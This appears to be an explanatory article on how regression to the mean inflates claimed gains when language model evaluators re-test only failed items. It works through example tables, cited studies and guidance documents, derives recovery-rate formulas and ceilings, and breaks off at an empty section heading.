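# Regression to the mean when re-testing items a language model first failed

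## Why re-tested failures improve without any real change

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme, noisy score to score closer to the average when measured again. It affects language model evaluations because evaluators often re-test only the tasks a model failed, using a better prompt or better tools, and count each new pass as an improvement. The model would have passed some of those tasks on the second attempt even with the original prompt and tools.

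An experiment on software repair gives an idea of how many failures pass on a second try. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, gave gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 75 real bugs from open-source Python projects and let it try each bug six times. An attempt passed if all the tests that expose the bug succeeded. Of 449 usable attempts, 268 passed and 181 failed. The researchers then reset the files and retried every failure with extra material in the prompt. With the fullest version, which added a lesson the model had written about its own failure and a digest of the test errors, 72 of the 181 retries passed. From that result alone, an evaluator could credit the new prompt with fixing 40% of failures.

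But the same team also retried the 181 failures with the original prompt, and 54 passed, three quarters as many as with the new prompt. The added material may explain some of the remaining difference of 18, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Pass probability and luck

An item is one task or question in an evaluation, scored pass or fail. A run is one attempt by the model at an item. The elicitation method is everything the evaluator sets up to get the model to perform: the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the budget and the scaffold (the program that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its commands). The pass probability, p, is the share of runs the model would pass on one item if the evaluator repeated the same method very many times. A better prompt can raise p, but a second run with the same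 method is just another random draw with the same p.

On many items, the model's probability p of passing is between 0 and 1 because a language model samples its output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. In a long task, one early draw can lead the model to open a different file, get a different error message and write a different fix.

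Results often vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, two configurations differed only in what happened after a first attempt failed, so their first attempts should have matched exactly. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still passed in one configuration and failed in the other. The same happened on 104 of 820 tasks with a second model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that whole-benchmark scores vary too. A score based on a single run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used.

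Some items vary more between runs than others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on the same 32 coding test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Even an item that passed every time may not be certain to pass, since an item with a pass probability (p) of 0.95 has about a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row. We can't observe p directly, and a single run gives only a pass or a fail, so an item that fails once could have a p of 0.1 or 0.8.

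### Choosing failures means choosing bad luck

Suppose an evaluation has 100 items, 50 easy ones with a p of 0.9 and 50 hard ones with a p of 0.3. Real items would vary more continuously, but two kinds are enough to show the mechanism. The table gives the expected counts when the evaluator runs every item twice and changes nothing in between.

| Items | Pass first run | Fail first run | Fail, then pass | Pass, then fail |
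|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy (p = 0.9) | 45 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 hard (p = 0.3) | 15 | 35 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 15 |

The 40 failures are mostly hard items, but each had some chance of passing, so each was also unlucky to fail. Selecting the failures therefore selects for bad luck as well as difficulty. The items are just as hard on the second run, but the bad luck doesn't carry over, so 15 of the 40 pass.

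Pass/fail scoring should make the effect easy to see. The failed set (the items the evaluator picked for re-testing because they failed) has a first-run score of exactly 0% by construction, so its score can't go down. Unless every item in the set has a pass probability p of zero, the set's expected score on the next run is above 0%.

The 60 items that passed the first run start at 100%, but they include some hard items that the model passed by luck. On the second run, 15 of them fail and 15 of the first-run failures pass, so the total stays at 60. The two counts in the table would balance with other numbers too, because any single item is as likely to fail and then pass as to pass and then fail, so long as p stays the same and the runs are independent. In a real pair of runs, the two counts will differ somewhat by chance.

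Regression is usually partial. The failed set in the example rises from 0% to 37.5%, still well short of the overall 60%, because it contains a larger share of hard items than the full set. It would rise to the overall average if all 100 items had the same p, and it would stay at 0% if every item had a p of exactly 0 or 1. The bug-fixing data fall between these two cases. Of the 181 failures that Ye and colleagues retried under five conditions, 63 never passed, 17 passed under all five, and 101 passed under some conditions but not others.

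The term comes from Francis Galton's work on heredity in the 1880s. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. He found that the children of unusually tall or short parents deviated from the average in the same direction, but only by about two thirds as much. He also noticed the reverse, that the parents of unusually tall men were, on average, less unusual in height than their sons.

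Regression to the mean also appears in reverse. Unusually tall sons tend to have parents closer to average height, even though a son's height cannot have affected his parents'. The same happens with models. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate user interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice under identical conditions on 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. That is about 48 tasks, and because the pass rate stayed the same, about 24 changed in each direction. So of the roughly 132 tasks that failed the first run, about 24 (18%) passed the second, although nothing had changed. Likewise, of the roughly 132 tasks that failed the second run, about 24 had passed the first. Someone who looked only at the tasks that failed the second run would conclude that the model had got worse.

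An evaluator who re-runs only the failures sees the 24 gains but none of the 24 losses. Adding those gains to the first-run passes would raise the score from 52.5% to about 61%, even though the model's measured performance had not changed.

The same two-way movement appears when researchers repeat a benchmark's recorded runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that repeat runs tended to score lower than recorded successes and higher than recorded failures. These changes nearly cancelled out across all tasks, leaving a mean change of +0.03 or less for every model. For Anthropic's Sonnet model, nearly a quarter of the variation in recorded scores came from which run the benchmark had saved. Movement in both directions also occurs in multi-agent systems. Alongside its re-runs of failures, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) re-ran 54 originally successful executions three times each,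 and found that some successes became failures and some failures became successes.

### The same mistake with schools, patients and faces

Regression to the mean has long misled researchers who study people. One of the clearest cases is Chile's 900 Schools Program (P-900), which directed resources to schools whose mean test scores fell below a cutoff. A school's mean changes from year to year for reasons unrelated to its teaching. For example, one year's pupils may be stronger than the next year's. The schools below the cutoff therefore included both weak schools and schools having a poor year, and scores in the second group would tend to recover with or without help.

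Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores*, showed that conventional estimates included this rebound in the programme's effect and so overstated that effect. They corrected for this with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it. The two groups have nearly the same scores and, on average, nearly the same luck, so they should rebound by about the same amount. Only one group gets the resources, so a gap between their later gains is evidence of what the resources did. After the correction, P-900 still raised test-score gains, though by much less than people had widely believed. Similarly, when regression to the mean inflates a language model's improvement on re-tested items, part of that improvement may still be real.

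Low scores can appear to improve a lot without any treatment. In *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Linden (2013) looked at 118 people in the control group of a health coaching study. They received no coaching and filled in a questionnaire on their physical health twice, three months apart. The 34 who scored lowest at first averaged 36.65 points, then 44.93 on the second questionnaire. If they had been coached, this rise of more than 8 points could have been mistaken for an effect of the coaching.

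*The need to control for regression to the mean* (Yu and Chen, 2015) demonstrates this even more plainly. Yu and Chen had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, then rate them again half an hour later. Earlier studies of this type had shown participants a group rating between the two rounds and found that their second ratings moved towards it. Yu and Chen told the students that a group rating existed but never showed it to them. The standard analysis still found a strong conformity effect. The hidden group rating tended to be below a student's first rating when that rating was high and above it when it was low, so regression to the mean looked like conformity. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with matching first ratings, the effect disappeared.

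### Practice, learning and memory

A person who scores better on a second test may really have changed. A practice effect is an improvement that comes from having taken the test before, for example because the format is familiar or because the person remembers a question and has looked up the answer. Learning is broader and includes whatever the person picked up between the tests. Both raise the person's underlying chance of success, whereas regression to the mean does not change that chance and reflects only how the cases were selected.

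In human data, regression to the mean is hard to separate from other causes of improvement, and Linden's health survey may be an example. The 34 low scorers rose by 8 points, while the other 84 people stayed about where they were. If those 84 truly did not move, the average of the whole group rose by about 2.4 points, which regression alone would not predict. Linden's standard formula, which assumes bell-shaped scores, predicted a rise of only 3.38 points for the low scorers. Linden attributes the difference to skewed data, which is plausible, but natural recovery or familiarity with the questionnaire could also explain part of it.

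A language model in an ordinary evaluation does not raise this problem. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour, stay the same between runs. Each run starts from the same prompt, with no trace of the first attempt, so the model cannot practise, get tired or try harder because it did badly last time. If the evaluator does not change the method, p stays the same, and the new passes among the old failures are entirely due to regression to the mean. This makes the effect easier to isolate than in almost any case in medicine or education.

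A re-test shows improvement without real change only if everything else stays the same between the two runs, and an evaluator can break this requirement without noticing. The provider may update the model. Files that the first attempt edited may remain in the workspace, which is why Ye and colleagues restored the original files before every retry. The prompt may also mention the failure. Four of their retry conditions did so on purpose, which gave the model information that the first run lacked. Because the weights had not changed, this is best described as a new elicitation method, to be judged by how far it outperforms the old one on the same failures. In a follow-up, they found that telling the model only that an earlier attempt had failed made no significant difference to how often the retry passed.

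Agents with persistent memory are the exception, because they write notes during one task and read them in later ones, so something carries over between runs even though the weights are fixed. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) tested several such designs and let them retry some of the items they had failed. The designs recovered between 10.7% and 37.9% of those items. Some of that recovery may be learning, but some is presumably chance on a second attempt. Each design also retried its own selection of failures, perhaps the more promising ones. The recovery rates alone cannot separate learning from the effects of chance and selection.

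For a model without such memory, it is easy to separate regression to the mean from real improvement. An evaluator can re-test a failed item with the old method, whereas nobody can make a Chilean school repeat the same year without the extra money. Later sections discuss this control. For the bug-fixing agent, each plain retry cost about two cents.

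## How to recognise an uplift claim that rests on re-tested failures

Uplift is the increase in pass rate that an evaluator attributes to a new elicitation method. A fair measurement runs the new and old methods on the same items, the same number of times. Claims that rest on re-tested failures differ from this in four main ways, and one claim can combine several of them. A reader can usually tell from the reported numbers that items were selected because they had failed, even if the evaluator never mentions it.

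### A recovery rate on its own

Some uplift claims report a recovery rate, the share of the failed set that passes on re-test, as in "The new prompt solved 40% of the tasks the model had failed." The claim includes no explicit comparison, so readers are likely to compare the 40% with the failed set's first-run score of 0%. That comparison is biased, because chance alone would probably have lifted the score above 0%. The recovery rate should instead be compared with the result of a plain re-run (a new run of the same items under the old method), like the one Ye and colleagues did for their bug fixes.

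*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) had no such comparison. The researchers had nine language models produce data in a fixed format. When an output broke the format, the model got the error message and another attempt. Since every retry included the error message, a retry might have succeeded because of the message or simply because it was an extra attempt, and the researchers state that their design cannot separate the two. They report first-attempt rates separately, so a reader can tell first-time successes from successes on a retry.

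Some claims include a retry baseline that differs from a plain re-run. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of self-correction in small language models, tested whether a generated hint helped or whether answering again was enough. For the baseline, the researchers replaced the hint with a short instruction that told the model its previous answer was wrong and asked for a final answer again. The average accuracy gain was only 2.45%, but the instruction also gave the model information. On a yes/no question, as the researchers point out, a model that learns its answer was wrong can simply switch. With four options, ruling one out raises the chance that a random guess is correct from 25% to 33%. A baseline like this mixes the effect of a second draw with the effect of leaked information.

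A new method benefits from the same leak if its retry prompt mentions the failure. People using the model for real work often have no answer key, so they couldn't give the model that information.

### A merged score compared with the first-run score

To get a merged score, an evaluator keeps the first-run passes and adds the failures that pass on re-test. The evaluator then compares this total with the first-run score. The two figures cover the same items, so the comparison looks fair, but only the failures got a second run. If the new method changes nothing, the merged score is simply pass@2 under another name. (Pass@k is the share of items that the model passes at least once in k runs.)

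A merged score also can't fall below the first-run score, however bad the new method is. The table gives the expected counts for the earlier example of 100 items if a new prompt makes the model worse at both kinds of item.

| Items | p, old prompt | p, new prompt | First-run passes, old prompt | Failures that pass with new prompt | Passes if all items get the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
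| 50 easy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 45 | 3.5 of 5 | 35 |
| 50 hard | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15 | 7 of 35 | 10 |
| All 100 | | | 60 | 10.5 of 40 | 45 |

The merged score is 70.5, an apparent gain of 10.5 points, but a full run with the new prompt would score 45, a loss of 15 points.

A less extreme version seems quite likely, because a new method can help on some items and hurt on others. For example, a prompt that tells an agent to check every step might fix careless errors but make the agent run out of budget on long tasks it used to finish. Re-testing only the failures would pick up the fixes but miss these losses. Re-running the failures without the new method wouldn't reveal the losses either. The evaluator has to run the new method on the items that first passed to find them.

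### Several new attempts against one old attempt

Allowing more attempts can produce an apparent gain even when the evaluator doesn't select failures. In the same example, the model with the old prompt passes 60 of the 100 items on a single run, but it would pass about 92 at least once if each item were run five times. If an evaluator compares pass@5 for a new method with pass@1 for the old one, most of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

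Re-testing only the failures inflates the score further. If the evaluator gives just the 40 failures five more attempts each and counts any success, about 34 of them would pass with nothing else changed, and the merged score would be 94.

Extra attempts are harder to spot when they happen inside the new method. A scaffold might generate several candidate answers and choose one, or let an agent try again whenever its own tests fail. If it does this without using the answer key, the improvement may be real and useful. But the evaluator can't credit the improvement to a new prompt inside the scaffold without giving the old prompt the same number of attempts.

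*VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control a computer, makes this kind of comparison. Each agent gets up to six trials at a task. The researchers tested three methods in which the model writes down lessons from its failures and uses them in later trials. They compared each method with six trials in which the model kept no memory of earlier ones, using three models in each of two web environments, MiniWoB and WebShop.

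Within six trials, retrying without memory solved between 82.5% and 87.3% of the MiniWoB tasks, depending on the model, and between 39% and 50% of the WebShop tasks. None of the three methods beat it in all six settings. The most consistent one beat it in five, but scored 45% against its 50% in the sixth. Someone who compared six trials with written lessons against a single trial without them would have credited the lessons with gains that came from repetition.

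### Repairs made only where the run failed

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to run an item again. If a server crashes halfway through, the result is weak evidence about the model. But they bias the score if they look for faults only among the failures. They then miss faults in passing runs, such as a bug that let a wrong answer through, so their repairs can raise the score but never lower it.

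METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, deliberately built this asymmetry into its March 2024 guidelines. Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks, then run it on a separate test set. They sort the failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. A spurious failure is easy to fix and doesn't reflect the model's underlying ability, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions or a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. A tradeoff has a fix that works for one task but could cause problems on others.

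When a failure on the test set is spurious, the evaluator may fix the fault and re-run the task, patch the fault and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The evaluator may do the same for other types of failure they decided to patch during development. All other failures still count as failures.

These options can add different numbers of passes. Suppose a model refuses 20 tasks and would pass 40% of them if it didn't refuse. Fixing the refusals and re-running the tasks would add about 8 passes, which is the right number if the refusals were the only problem. Counting the refused runs as successes would add 20. The effect of patching a run and continuing it is harder to assess, because the run keeps any good or bad luck from before the fault and only the rest is sampled again.

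Re-running a failed item is fair only if the fault found in the transcript caused the failure. A long transcript can contain many small mistakes, whether or not the agent succeeds. An evaluator who reads only failed transcripts may find a formatting slip in a run that failed for another reason, or through bad luck, and give that item another chance to pass. METR's guidelines offer some protection, since under them a spurious failure should recur, mostly in the same direction, and be recognisable to an attentive person without expert knowledge. But the slip might be just as common in the runs that passed, and the evaluator won't know without reading some of those too.

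Other rules in the guidelines also favour higher scores. Evaluators may not use their discretion over re-runs to lower the total score, and METR treats a significantly lower score after removing or redoing runs as evidence of gaming. Evaluators should alter and re-run a task because of a suspicious success only if they have found a clear bug or a new human baseline shows that the task has become easier. Outside reviewers check that each failure has an explanation, but they do no matching check on each success.

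METR did this to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do that work first. Someone who steals a model can fine-tune it, and users may find prompts that the evaluator missed. METR also noted that outside evaluators might worry that a model had been tweaked specifically to fail the tests. An estimate that errs on the high side is a sensible safety margin if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous capability.

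The same estimate is a poor measure of uplift. The difference between the scores before and after repairs combines the effect of the repairs with the effect of extra draws and, where the evaluator counted failed runs as successes, the effect of that assumption. METR did not present the estimate as uplift, and described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had yet to try in a full evaluation. It also advised evaluators to put a reference model such as GPT-4 through the whole procedure, which helps because comparing two models that both received generous treatment is fairer than comparing a repaired score with an unrepaired one.

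When repairs are unavoidable, a full account of them lets readers judge how much they affected the results. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models can improve the scaffold they run in, using the interactive games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Besides the 2,025 scores they used, the researchers list 105 additional attempts. Of these, 49 had a recorded infrastructure cause, mostly server timeouts, and 11 had failed validation checks. The other 45 were incomplete, with no recorded cause or explanation. When the scaffold itself exited with an error in an otherwise clean attempt, the researchers scored the result as it stood instead of repairing it.

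To test how much the affected runs mattered, they then left out the seven lineages (chains of scaffold versions) whose final comparison included such a run. The remaining gain on games held out from development was only 1.02. But all seven lineages had originally shown improvements, so this removed good results selectively. The 1.02 may therefore be too low, just as a score with selective repairs may be too high.

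### What official guidance covers

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the institute's checklist for its own researchers. They should establish an appropriate baseline, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage, in which information about the test items influences the method under test. They report negative results as well as positive ones. The checklist also covers "detecting and fixing egregious failures". The post does not mention re-testing only the failures, or specify whether the baseline should be rerun when the new method is run. An evaluator relying on the post alone could treat the first run as the baseline and believe that this was enough.

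*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to develop prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final result. It calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. It also recommends running several trials per item and recording every change.

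An evaluator who followed this advice would avoid much of the problem, because nobody would have picked the final items for having failed. For debugging, the document advises evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs", and to consider re-running the affected parts of the evaluation, but it does not advise them to check a matching sample of passing runs or to repeat the old method on the failures. The document does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes evaluations of agents, although the network expects many of its practices to apply to them.

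In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers say the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They use five runs per task in their own work and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, warning that a single run can significantly overestimate or underestimate an agent's performance. Neither NIST's introduction nor the Princeton comment mentions re-testing only the failures. Repeated runs would show how much outcomes vary, but an evaluator could still repeat only the failed items.

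### Benchmarks made of questions that models failed

Some benchmarks are built from questions that models have already failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts. Each question was tried on several leading models and went to human review only if they couldn't answer it or, for a multiple-choice question, if on average they did worse than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. If a model gave the right answer with faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options. Contributors could therefore make a question harder after a lucky success, but questions that models failed through bad luck still went forward.

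The filtering leaves a large set of questions that the filtering models failed, and those models should score above zero when they try it again. Phan and colleagues did find non-zero scores, which they attribute to noise in the models' output. They chose to leave in questions that models sometimes get right, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Guessing alone could account for scores of a few per cent. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. A model that guessed at random on those and failed everything else would average at most 4.8%. Four of the eight models in the paper's main results scored below that, from GPT-4o at 2.7% to Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6%. These models weren't necessarily guessing, but a score in that range is weak evidence of ability.

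A model that took no part in the filtering can score well through skill, since nobody chose the questions based on its failures. Comparing it with a model used for filtering is still unfair, even if neither model's answers vary between runs. Suppose models A and B can each answer 50 of 100 questions, with 25 in common. If the benchmark keeps only the 50 questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they were equally good on the full set. The comparison is unfair in the same way when an evaluator tests a new elicitation method on the old method's failures.

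Averaging over repeated runs gives a steadier score but does not remove this selection. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which presents a checked and revised version of the exam, reports each model's average over five runs per item. Unlike pass@5, this average doesn't tend to rise just because there are more runs.

*ZeroBench*, a visual reasoning benchmark, went further and filtered its questions until the best models scored 0%. That score applied to both pass@1 and pass^5, the share of questions a model passes in all five runs. Some questions could still have had a pass probability above zero. For example, a model that passed a question in four runs out of five would get no credit for it under pass^5. Neither metric measures how many questions the original models would have solved at least once in repeated sampling.

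A year later, the best scores were 6% on pass^5 and 19% on pass@5. Newer models may account for the rise, so the rise alone is not evidence of regression to the mean. The gap between the two scores suggests variation between runs. If one model achieved both, it passed 13% of the questions in some runs but not in others. The fair measure of progress is the rise from 0% to 6% on pass^5, because comparing the 19% with the original 0% on pass@1 would compare five attempts with one.

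### What to ask of any claim

- How did the evaluator choose the items? If the denominator equals the number of earlier failures, the claim is about a failed set, whatever the headline calls it.
- How many runs did each method get on each item, and did the evaluator average them or count a pass in any one of them?
- Did the items that passed the first time get a run with the new method? If not, the evaluator cannot know how many of them it would now fail.
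- Did the evaluator repeat the old method on the same items, from a clean start and without telling the model that it had failed?
- If the evaluator repaired or excluded any runs, did the search for faults cover the passing runs too?

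## How to calculate the gain that chance alone would produce

An evaluator can calculate how many failures a plain re-run should recover from the average pass probability and how much the pass probability varies between items. In a benchmark of 200 items, for example, a model might never pass 80, pass another 60 half the time and always pass the other 60. The table gives the expected results for one run of all 200 items and a plain re-run of the failures.

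| Items | First-run passes | First-run failures | Failures that pass on a plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with p = 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 with p = 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 60 with p = 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All 200 | 90 | 110 | 15 |

The first-run score is 90 out of 200, or 45%. In the plain re-run, the model passes 15 of the 110 items it first failed, a recovery rate of 13.6%. Adding those 15 to the first-run passes gives a merged score of 105 out of 200, or 52.5%, although the model is no better than before.

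### The recovery formula

The same calculation works for any mixture of items. Let m and v be the mean and variance of p across all items.

An item fails the first run with probability 1 − p and passes the second with probability p. The chance that it does both is p(1 − p), or p − p². The average of this over all items is m minus the average of p². Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, the average of p² is m² + v. The share of all items that should fail and then pass is therefore:

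average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − v

The share that should fail the first run is 1 − m. Dividing the first share by the second gives the recovery rate:

expected recovery rate = m − v/(1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.45. The average of p² is 0.375, so v is 0.375 − 0.2025 = 0.1725. The formula gives 0.45 − 0.1725/0.55 = 0.136, which matches the table.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of repeatability, r, the share of the variance in pass/fail outcomes that lies between items. The total variance of a pass/fail outcome is m(1 − m), so r = v/(m(1 − m)). Substituting this into the formula gives:

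expected recovery rate = m(1 − r)

In the example, r is 0.1725/0.2475, or about 0.697, and 0.45 × (1 − 0.697) again gives about 13.6%. Failed items should therefore pass a re-test at the overall pass rate times 1 − r, which is lower the more outcomes depend on the item rather than the run.

Other papers use different names for r and the variances used to calculate it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variance of an evaluation into data variance, from differences in difficulty between questions, and prediction variance, from the model giving different answers to the same question. For pass/fail scores, data variance is v and prediction variance is the average of p(1 − p). Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which equals r for pass/fail scores,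 alongside accuracy.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation multiplies 1 − p by p, which is correct only if p is the same in both runs and the runs are independent given p, meaning that for a fixed p the first result does not affect the second. Language models can meet the independence condition because, as Wang points out, they can produce independent answers to the same question.

The set-up around the model can still break either assumption. If the software returns a stored response when a prompt is repeated, failures will repeat and the recovery rate will be lower than the formula gives. If a server fault lowered p during the first run but not the second, the recovery rate will be higher. Evaluators should check for problems like these when a plain re-run recovers far more or far fewer items than expected.

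The formula works for any distribution of p, and the items do not have to be independent. If 20 questions use the same document, the model may tend to pass or fail them together, which makes the number of recoveries less predictable but does not change its expected value.

### The false gain in a merged score

The merged score rises by the number of recoveries divided by the number of items. An item that passes a single run with probability p fails the first run and passes the second with probability p(1 − p), so the expected false gain is the average of p(1 − p) over all items. This is also the difference between pass@2 and pass@1. An item passes at least one of two runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², and subtracting p leaves p − p², which equals p(1 − p).

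The false gain is m(1 − m)(1 − r). In the example, this is 0.2475 × 0.303 = 0.075, which is the 7.5-point rise from 45% to 52.5%.

One plain re-run of the failures can be expected to add at most 25 points. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25, which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses as the maximum variance of a pass/fail outcome. The expected gain reaches 25 points only if p = 0.5 on every item. A reader who knows the first-run score, m, can set a tighter limit. Under these assumptions r cannot be below zero, so the false gain cannot exceed m(1 − m). At a first-run score of 10% or 90%, for example, the limit is 9 points.

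Mustahsan and colleagues measured r for several models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning, calculation or tool use. They ran most models 64 times per question and found values from 0.304 to 0.774. The first two rows of the next table apply the formulas to their results for GAIA's hardest level. The last two rows use two imaginary agents they describe, which have the same accuracy but different repeatability.

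| Model | Pass rate | r | Expected recovery rate | Expected merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 16.4% | 53.4% |
| Imaginary agent, more repeatable | 73% | 0.66 | 24.8% | 79.7% |
| Imaginary agent, less repeatable | 73% | 0.30 | 51.1% | 86.8% |

GPT-4o's outcomes were much less repeatable than GPT-5's, but its false gain in points is smaller because it had so few passes to begin with. Relative to its initial score, its gain is larger. If someone reported that a new prompt "raised the score by two thirds" on these questions, the second attempt alone could explain the increase. The pass rate alone isn't enough to calculate the false gain. The two imaginary agents both score 73%, but a plain re-run should add about 7 points for one and 14 for the other.

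### More than one attempt per failure

Some evaluators retry each failed item several times and count it as passed if any retry passes. After k retries, a failed item has had k + 1 attempts, so the merged score equals pass@(k + 1). In the 200-item example, only the 30 failed items with p = 0.5 can pass on a retry, and each round of retries should recover half of those that remain.

| Retries per failure | Expected recoveries out of 110 | Recovery rate | Merged score |
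|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13.6% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 20.5% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 26.25 | 23.9% | 58.1% |
| Unlimited | 30 | 27.3% | 60% |

The first retry adds the most, because the items that keep failing are increasingly the ones the model cannot do. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar pattern when small code models repeatedly attempted programming problems. The models had achieved between 46% and 53% of the attainable gain by the second iteration, and by the seventh, further iterations added almost nothing.

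With several retries, the answer depends on the shape of the variation in p as well as on m and r. *Quantifying and Estimating Regression to the Mean Effect for Bivariate Beta-Binomial Distribution* (2024) applies the theory of regression to the mean to the beta-binomial model, which assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with the same m and r as the example's three-kind mixture would give the same 13.6% recovery after one retry and a similar figure after three (25.1%, against 23.9% for the mixture). After ten retries, it would give about 39%, against only 27% for the mixture, because it includes many items with a small but real chance of passing, and ten attempts are enough to recover some of them. m and r alone are therefore not enough to extrapolate from one plain re-run to ten.

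### The highest recovery rate that chance can explain

The formula reproduces the two extremes from the first section. If every p is 0 or 1, r is 1 and nothing recovers. If every item has the same p, r is 0 and the failed set returns all the way to m. *A method for quantifying the regression to the mean effect* (Wilson, 2016) illustrates a full return with 1,000 fair coins. If someone tosses them all and then re-tosses only those that came up heads, the share of heads in that group should fall from 100% to 50%. Re-tossing only the tails would raise it from 0% to 50%.

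Every other benchmark lies between these extremes. Because a variance can't be negative, m − v/(1 − m) can't be greater than m, so the expected recovery rate of a single plain re-run is never higher than the overall pass rate. If a paper reports that one new attempt recovered a larger share of the failures than the old method passed on the full set, regression to the mean alone does not predict a result that high.

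The corresponding ceiling for k retries is pass@k under the old method. To prove this, write q for an item's chance of failing, 1 − p. The recovery rate within k retries is 1 minus the average of q^(k+1) divided by the average of q. Pass@k is 1 minus the average of q^k. The recovery rate is therefore no higher than pass@k so long as:

average of q^(k+1) ≥ (average of q) × (average of q^k)

For any two items with failure chances a and b, the product (a − b)(a^k − b^k) is never negative, because a^k is larger than b^k whenever a is larger than b. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging over all pairs of items gives twice the left side of the inequality minus twice the right side. This average can't be negative either, so the left side is at least as large as the right. Intuitively, harder items are more likely to be in the failed set, so a random item from that set is harder on average than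 one from the full benchmark.

An evaluator who ran the old method only once doesn't know its pass@k, but can calculate a looser ceiling from the pass rate alone. For a given m, pass@k is highest when all items have the same p, so it can't exceed 1 − (1 − m)^k. In the example, the true pass@3 is about 56%, and the looser ceiling is about 83%. The recovery rate over three retries would have to be very high to exceed that ceiling.

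Some claims include results only for the failed set, so the reader doesn't know m. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, dealt with a similar gap in medical studies by trying a range of reasonable values for the population mean, and a reader can do the same with m. A single-attempt recovery rate of 40% would exceed the ceiling if the old method's pass rate was 25% but not if it was 55%, and the reader may know enough about the benchmark to rule out one of these.

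#### Using the ceiling on a real result

These ceilings apply to expected values, so a small re-test can exceed them by luck. If a model has p = 0.5 on every item and an evaluator re-runs ten failures, six or more will pass about 38% of the time. With 100 failures, the chance that 60 or more pass is about 3%. The first-run pass rate is also only an estimate of m, so a recovery rate slightly above it is weak evidence that anything but chance produced the gain.

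The ceiling also holds only if the evaluator re-tests all the failed items or a random sample of them, not just the failures that looked most promising. In the 200-item example, an evaluator who read the transcripts and re-ran only the 30 unlucky failures would recover 50% of them, which is more than the 45% pass rate, even though nothing had changed.

A new method can help and still have a recovery rate below the ceiling. In the example, it would have to recover 50 of the 110 failures to exceed 45%. Even if it fixed all 30 unlucky failures, it would still have to solve 20 items that the old method could never pass, and many useful improvements would be smaller than that.

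In the bug-fixing experiment by Ye and colleagues, the first-attempt pass rate puts the ceiling at 59.7%. The plain retry's recovery rate was half the ceiling, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5. The fullest version of the new prompt also stayed well below the ceiling, so readers could not have told whether the prompt helped without the plain retry for comparison. The formula gives a much more useful benchmark once r is known, and a later section explains how to estimate r.

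### Why recoveries and losses should balance

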